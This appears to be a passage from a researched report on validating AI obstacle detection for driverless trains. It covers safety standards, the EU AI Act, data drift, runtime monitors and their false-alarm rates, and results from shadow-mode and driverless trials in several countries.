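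German standards bodies have published some of what a test protocol would need. Reinel and colleagues report that safe.trAIn produced two specifications for AI in rail. The first, described in DIN's *Terminology*, defines shared terms but sets no requirements for test data or validation procedures. The second is the specification for railway ODDs mentioned earlier. VDE, a German electrical engineering association, says it gives companies and test centres a reliable basis for defining operating limits. DIN SPEC 91516 adds ways to measure human performance. Together they provide much of the vocabulary for a protocol, but the required tests and pass marks are still missing.

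### What the technical standards require

None of the main safety standards for rail, road or aviation that mention AI supplies a robustness threshold.

| Document | Field | What it contains on AI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 50716 | Railway software | A general description of the challenges, in an annex | Published in 2023 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | A process for building a safety argument | Published in December 2024 |
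| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Aviation | A process for developing and certifying products that use AI | Unreleased in January 2025 |
| prEN 18229-2 | All sectors | Accuracy and robustness | In preparation |

EN 50716 offers railways the least help because, as mentioned earlier, it gives no guidance on certifying AI.

ISO/PAS 8800 goes further by dividing the work into choosing and designing the AI system, specifying and collecting data, analysing safety, and verification and validation. Each phase produces evidence for the safety argument. But Zeller and Schnitzer point out that the document specifies no safety requirements for the AI to meet, so a car maker that follows the whole process must still decide how well its detector has to perform in fog.

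The aviation standard is a joint project of the European body EUROCAE and the American body SAE. They planned to publish it at the end of 2024, but Thomas and Conrad found that it was still unreleased as of January 2025. Thomas and Conrad also describe an alternative called overarching properties, in which developers argue that a system has three properties: intent (its specified behaviour is what people want), correctness (it behaves as specified) and innocuity (any additional behaviour is harmless). This approach needs no universal metric, but it leaves assessors to judge each argument.

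Thomas and Conrad expect railways to adapt methods from road and aviation in the coming years. The processes should transfer more easily than the numbers, because a train's braking distance and possible responses are so different from those of a car or an aircraft.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of robustness but does not define that level. It directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

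This requirement does not apply directly to trains. The Act lists the EU's rail interoperability directive in Section B of its Annex I. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended law, shows that only a few articles apply to products covered by that section, and Article 15 is not one of them. Article 106 adds a paragraph to the rail directive that requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account in new rail rules. This duty has applied since 27 July 2026.

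The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, entered into force on the same day, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI in the products listed in Annex I to 2 August 2028. The new date does not change the position for trains, whose manufacturers will have to meet a robustness requirement based on Article 15 only once the Commission has written one into rail law.

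The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of "safety component". According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the term should include only AI systems that could harm people's health and safety or property. Obstacle detection on a driverless train clearly still qualifies.

EU lawmakers have moved further towards separate rules for each sector. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reports that they transferred machinery to Section B as well, to avoid overlap between the AI Act and the machinery regulation. This favours common principles with thresholds for each industry, but does not guarantee that anyone will set those thresholds.

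European standards are meant to supply the technical detail, but they are late. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially listed, can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026, while the others were still in development.

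The planned prEN 18229 series on trustworthy AI covers robustness. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists one part on accuracy and robustness, with a German draft due in January 2027. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists accuracy as a separate part. Both describe their documents as "not specific to any particular sector".

The first edition may also leave some objections unanswered. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that an AI standard can skip the final vote if the earlier consultation is positive. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version. If a railway body commented that the robustness part did not suit trains, the standard could still appear without the change. Since the standard is meant for every sector, it is unlikely to specify how far ahead a train must detect a person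 in fog, so the railways and their authorities would still decide that.

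## Does robustness measured before approval last once trains are running?

A railway approves a perception system based on tests from one period, then runs it for years while the line, the people near it and the sensors change. The test results may stop applying without anyone noticing, so developers want software that checks the system during operation. There is little evidence that such checks work on trains.

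### What changes after approval

A perception system that passes its tests in March could perform worse in June because the train or its surroundings have changed. On the train, a lens cover may get scratched or a camera mount may work loose. Outside it, bushes grow, operators buy new trains and track workers get new jackets. *Automatic Shunting* (2023), a report by the Dutch rail infrastructure manager ProRail, describes tests of an automated freight locomotive between 2020 and 2022 in which overhanging grass blocked some sensors' view.

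The track can change too. During the Dutch stabling trial mentioned earlier, maintenance work altered the infrastructure and made it harder for the team to keep its data accurate (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026, *Results of automatically stabling a train*).

Detection ranges for people were measured with a mannequin in a reflective vest, because that is how people in a shunting yard dress. The results may not hold where people dress differently. Suppose a detector finds 98% of people in vests and 90% of everyone else. If 60% of the people in the approval tests wear vests, its recall is 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.948. On a line where only 10% wear them, its recall is 0.908. The share of people it misses rises from 5.2% to 9.2%, although the detector is the same.

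Developers also change the network itself. Railways usually update safety software months or years apart because reassessment takes so long, according to Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues (2023) in *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance*. They expect neural networks to need updates more often, for example after an anomaly in service, a change in operating conditions or a new legal requirement.

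An update can fix one weakness and create another. Retraining on foggy images might raise recall in fog but lower it at night, so the old test results do not automatically apply to the new version. Zeller and colleagues propose testing each version alone, then in simulation, on the train's hardware and on the track, before an independent safety assessment. They do not specify how assessors could reuse results from the previous version. If assessors could reuse none, every update would require hundreds or thousands of new encounters with obstacles.

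In the first week of driverless running in the Dutch trial, several updates had to work together, and the team struggled to trace the causes of faults. In the second week, the team postponed major fixes to keep the system stable. A railway in regular service may likewise have to choose between keeping a known weakness and installing a fix that nobody has assessed.

### Changed inputs and changed answers

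Researchers distinguish data drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in the correct output for a given input. If *x* is an image and *y* is the correct output, data drift is a change in *P*(*x*), the probability of each kind of image, and concept drift is a change in *P*(*y* | *x*), the probability of each output given the image.

New jackets cause data drift because people look different in the images but should still be labelled as people. Concept drift would occur if an authority reduced the minimum size of obstacle for which a train must stop. A cardboard box that the system had been right to ignore would then count as an obstacle, although it looked the same. Developers can deal with data drift by adding new images, but after concept drift they also have to correct the labels on old ones.

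The safe.trAIn project's list of AI safety concerns includes both data drift and concept drift. Zeller and Schnitzer treat only data drift as relevant to the driverless regional train, because they assume that the obstacles it must detect, such as humans, will not change significantly during the train's lifetime.

This is convincing for deciding whether an object is a person, but less so for questions that depend on rules, such as which objects count as obstacles or how close to the track a person may stand. The project's 2023 paper lists new legislation as a reason for retraining and includes concept drift among the things to look for during operation. However, a railway knows in advance when a rule will change, so it can review the labels and thresholds then and doesn't need a live detector for this kind of concept drift.

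### How a runtime monitor works

A runtime monitor is software that checks the perception system while the train is moving. Suppose a train runs into a bank of fog. A monitor could respond in four steps:

1. It compares the camera image with the training data. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and the monitor calculates how far these are from the features of the training images. If the distance is above a threshold, the image counts as unfamiliar.
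2. It checks the network's confidence. If the confidence is low, or several networks disagree, the output counts as uncertain.
3. It compares the camera's detections with those from other sensors and with a map. A lidar might report an object that the camera has missed, or a mast on the map might be missing from both.
4. It chooses a reaction, such as slowing the train, stopping it or alerting the control centre.

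For the first step, safe.trAIn's 2025 slides present PROWL, a method that stores typical features of each kind of object in the ODD and flags any part of an image that matches none of them. In the examples, it flagged a shopping cart and a signal box, neither of which was in the demonstration's ODD. Signal boxes are ordinary railway buildings, so the list of known objects would have to be long to prevent needless alarms. The slides give no detection or false-alarm rates.

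A network can interpret an unfamiliar image correctly and can miss a person in an ordinary scene, so some researchers try to predict the errors directly. The 2026 paper *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* is about detecting when an object detector misses safety-critical objects.

For the third step, safe.trAIn's design combines a map with camera and lidar detectors, one of which uses no AI. A disagreement reveals an error, but agreement is weaker evidence that the detections are correct, because dense fog can affect both sensors.

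A map could also help measure visibility. If the system normally detects a mast from 400 m but today detects it only from 250 m, the train could slow to about 80 km/h, from which it can stop within 250 m at the deceleration of 1 m/s² used earlier. The same measurement, repeated in clear weather over several months, could reveal an ageing lens. But a large mast may be visible when a person at the same distance is not, so the railway would need a safety margin.

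The Dutch trial tested the fourth step for technical faults. When the perception computer failed or the train lost its position, the train applied its full service brake and could not move until the fault cleared. A remote driver was able to take over after such a stop. These faults are much easier to detect than cases where a network confidently misses a person.

In Zhang and colleagues' example of that harder case, a detector finds no objects in a 20-frame sequence, although a bicycle is lying across the rails. Software marks the detector as unreliable, and a second, more general AI model finds the bicycle. But the software gives this warning because the detector found no people or cars, which is normal on a clear line. If every empty result triggered the warning, the second model would be in use most of the time.

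### Scoring a monitor

A monitor's detection rate is the share of unfamiliar images it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of familiar images it flags. Suppose a monitor gives four unfamiliar images scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five familiar ones scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Both rates depend on the threshold score for flagging an image.

| Flag images scoring above | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
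|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 75% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 40% |

Researchers often fix the detection rate at 95% and report the false-alarm rate at that setting. In this example, detecting at least 95% means detecting all four images, so the false-alarm rate is 40%. Some papers instead fix the share of familiar images that the monitor accepts and report how many unfamiliar ones it accepts. The two figures can have the same name but are not interchangeable.

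The AUROC (area under the ROC curve), used earlier for obstacle pixels, summarises performance across all thresholds. For this monitor it is 0.85, because the unfamiliar image scores higher than the familiar one in 17 of the 20 pairs. A railway uses only one threshold at a time, so the false-alarm rate at a fixed detection rate is more useful. That detection rate should come from the safety case, since 95% is only a convention.

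Both metrics also depend on which unfamiliar images the testers choose, because a monitor that easily distinguishes a snowstorm from a sunny day may not detect a fallen branch.

### How a low false-alarm rate still stops trains

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of familiar images and the train stops at every flag. At ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, the monitor would raise 36 false alarms an hour.

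The flagged images usually come in groups, because a shadow or reflection stays in view for a while. If each group lasts two seconds, or 20 images, the train makes 1.8 false stops an hour. That is 18,000 times the limit of one false emergency stop per 10,000 hours cited earlier. To meet the limit, the monitor could wrongly flag at most about one image in 18 million.

If errors were independent, requiring three flagged images in a row would cut the rate of false stops to 36,000 × 0.001³ = 0.000036 an hour, or one in about 28,000 hours. But it would not reduce the false stops caused by groups of 20 similar images.

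How much disruption each stop causes depends on how the train restarts. Digitale Schiene Deutschland said in December 2025 that the AutomatedTrain system would not restart by itself after automatic braking, because a person can currently assess the situation more reliably and quickly. If each assessment took three minutes, 200 trains that each made 1.8 false stops an hour would keep 18 controllers busy full-time.

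Correct alarms can also stop traffic. If fog lasts all morning, a monitor that flags every image would keep the train stationary throughout. Slowing to a speed that suits the visibility would be more practical, but the software would then have to estimate visibility as well as recognise that something is wrong.

### What safe.trAIn did not demonstrate

The safe.trAIn slides list monitoring during operation as one of five pillars of the safety case, meant to compensate for the greater uncertainty of AI and for possible changes in operating conditions. But Zeller and Schnitzer report that the project did not demonstrate three of the capabilities this monitoring would require.

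| Capability | What it requires | Result in safe.trAIn |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising unfamiliar situations | Reliable detection of scenes that were not in the training data | Not demonstrated |
| Monitoring uncertainty | A reliable check during operation, after developers have reduced uncertainty from the domain, the data and the model | Not addressed |
| Detecting data drift | Real-time detection of falling performance and changing inputs | Methods exist, but the project did not apply them |

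The slides describe uncertainty handling as "partially implemented", for instance when the system combines detections from several sensors. This may be consistent with the paper, since software can calculate an uncertainty that nobody has shown to be reliable.

Falling performance is difficult to detect because nobody labels the images from a train in service. Changes in the images are easier to measure, but the result depends on which earlier images they are compared with. Suppose haze on a lens reduces contrast by 1% a week, and the monitor raises an alarm at a change of 5%. If it compares each week's images with the previous week's, it never raises an alarm, although the camera loses 41% of its contrast in a year. Comparing them with images from the approval tests would trigger an alarm in the sixth week, but might also trigger one every winter, so the railway would need reference images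 from each season.

The project therefore relied on monitoring to make up for weaknesses in its other evidence without showing that the monitoring worked. It could still argue that the train was safe under the tested conditions, but it had no proven way to detect when those conditions no longer applied.

### Running the software beside a driver

Developers can collect evidence from ordinary journeys by running the software in shadow mode. Zeller and colleagues recommend this as the first stage of field testing, before a second stage in which the software controls the train.

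Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Equipping an Electric Multiple Unit with a Sensor-Based Obstacle Detection System* (2026) describes the Stuttgart train mentioned earlier, which moved to the region in February 2026 and began test runs between Esslingen and Kirchheim. A qualified driver always drives, because the train is not authorised for driverless operation on the national network. The conversion did not affect the train's existing authorisation, so the obstacle detection can run in the background. The project ended in September, so the test runs did not cover a full year of weather.

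In Berlin, Siemens Mobility and the S-Bahn operator installed a similar system on a train in daily service. According to Railmarket's *Siemens Mobility: new obstacle detection system*, the system records data without drivers or passengers noticing. Railway International describes a planned year of tests in all seasons, with measurements in rain, fog, snow and dirt. Railway Technology reports that Thales, Invision AI and the transit agency Metrolinx completed an 18-month programme in Toronto, which included shadow running on several lines. None of the three projects appears to have published miss rates or false-alarm rates.

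Shadow mode is better suited to measuring false alarms than misses. Whenever the software would have braked, developers can check the recording. If the software misses an obstacle, there may be no sign of the error unless the driver brakes or sounds the horn. At the earlier estimate of one obstacle every 760 hours, a train would also meet only six or seven in a year of service.

Even the false-alarm rate takes a long time to establish. Showing with 95% confidence that a system makes fewer than one false emergency stop per 10,000 hours would require about 30,000 hours of operation without one. Six trains could together run that many hours in a year, but the developers could not change the software during that time.

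### Trials in which the software drove

Braakman and colleagues report 49 driverless runs between Hengelo and Enschede from June to September 2025. The train covered about 392 km in 9 hours and 45 minutes, with a safety driver on board. All runs took place in daylight and mostly in dry weather.

The team reports no missed obstacles, but most of the obstacles in the driving tests were buffer stops or other trains, and the obstacle tests took place in good weather at 20 km/h. An error that never occurred in 9 hours and 45 minutes could still happen as often as about once every three hours, at 95% confidence.

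People standing behind the safety line on a platform and trains on neighbouring tracks in curves triggered false detections. These often made the train slow down in stations.

The team calculated that the train could go at most 34 km/h and still stop within 50 m, the distance at which its stereo camera consistently detected a person. At that speed, it travels 9 m during a one-second reaction time and another 40 m while braking at 1.1 m/s². At 80 km/h, the highest speed in the driving tests, it needs 247 m to stop, so the safety driver was essential on the faster parts of the route. The team suggests considering a limit of 30 km/h there.

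The earlier freight trial, which used cameras and radar, achieved much longer detection ranges. ProRail reports that the locomotive detected people and cars at around 300 m and wagons at around 450 m, at speeds of up to 30 km/h. The final demonstration, in November 2022, took place in heavy fog. The system performed as well as before and detected objects that people could not see.

This is encouraging, and radar may explain why the system did so much better than the camera-only detectors in Chengdu. But the result comes from a single foggy day, and the developers had trained the system on the obstacles used in the tests. Low sun did make detection harder. ProRail states that the data do not support any statistical conclusion about missed obstacles or false alarms, and the partners advised against driverless operation in yards without signalling. Their main concern was that the system read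 the position of points from a flag beside the track, whereas a driver has to check the moving blade.

Digitale Schiene Deutschland wrote in 2025 that it planned no safety-relevant functions based on AI for the AutomatedTrain project. The system reacts the same way to every object on the track, without classifying it, so new kinds of obstacle are less of a concern. Dirt and fog can still prevent the sensors from detecting obstacles.

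Elsewhere, public information consists mainly of announcements. *Hitachi Rail tests driverless operation on Blues tri-mode train in Italy* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2026) describes a trial with the Italian infrastructure manager RFI and the operator Trenitalia. In August 2026, the Chinese newspaper *Securities Times* published a statement from the signalling company CRSC that an automated shunting system made by its subsidiary Casco had passed its on-site acceptance tests.

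The Moscow metro's experimental train began tests in January 2026, without passengers and with a driver in the cab. Six months later, Mayor Sergey Sobyanin claimed that it had covered over 4,000 km without the driver having to intervene, and that it recognised objects up to 200 m away, according to the Moskva news agency. In late July, a metro official told Vesti.ru that the distance was more than 3,000 km. By November, the transport department reported over 10,000 km, according to the radio station Govorit Moskva, and expected the train to run regularly among other trains by the end of the year. Sobyanin plans for it to carry passengers from 2027.

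A distance covered without interventions is weak evidence of reliable obstacle detection unless the operator also reports how many obstacles the train met. Tserkovny (2026) reports in the Russian magazine *Profil* that the developers of TunnelGuard, another system for driverless metros, claim it reduces false emergency stops. Both systems work in tunnels, where there is no fog, snow or low sun, so even a long record of safe running there would not show how well a perception system works in those conditions on an open line.
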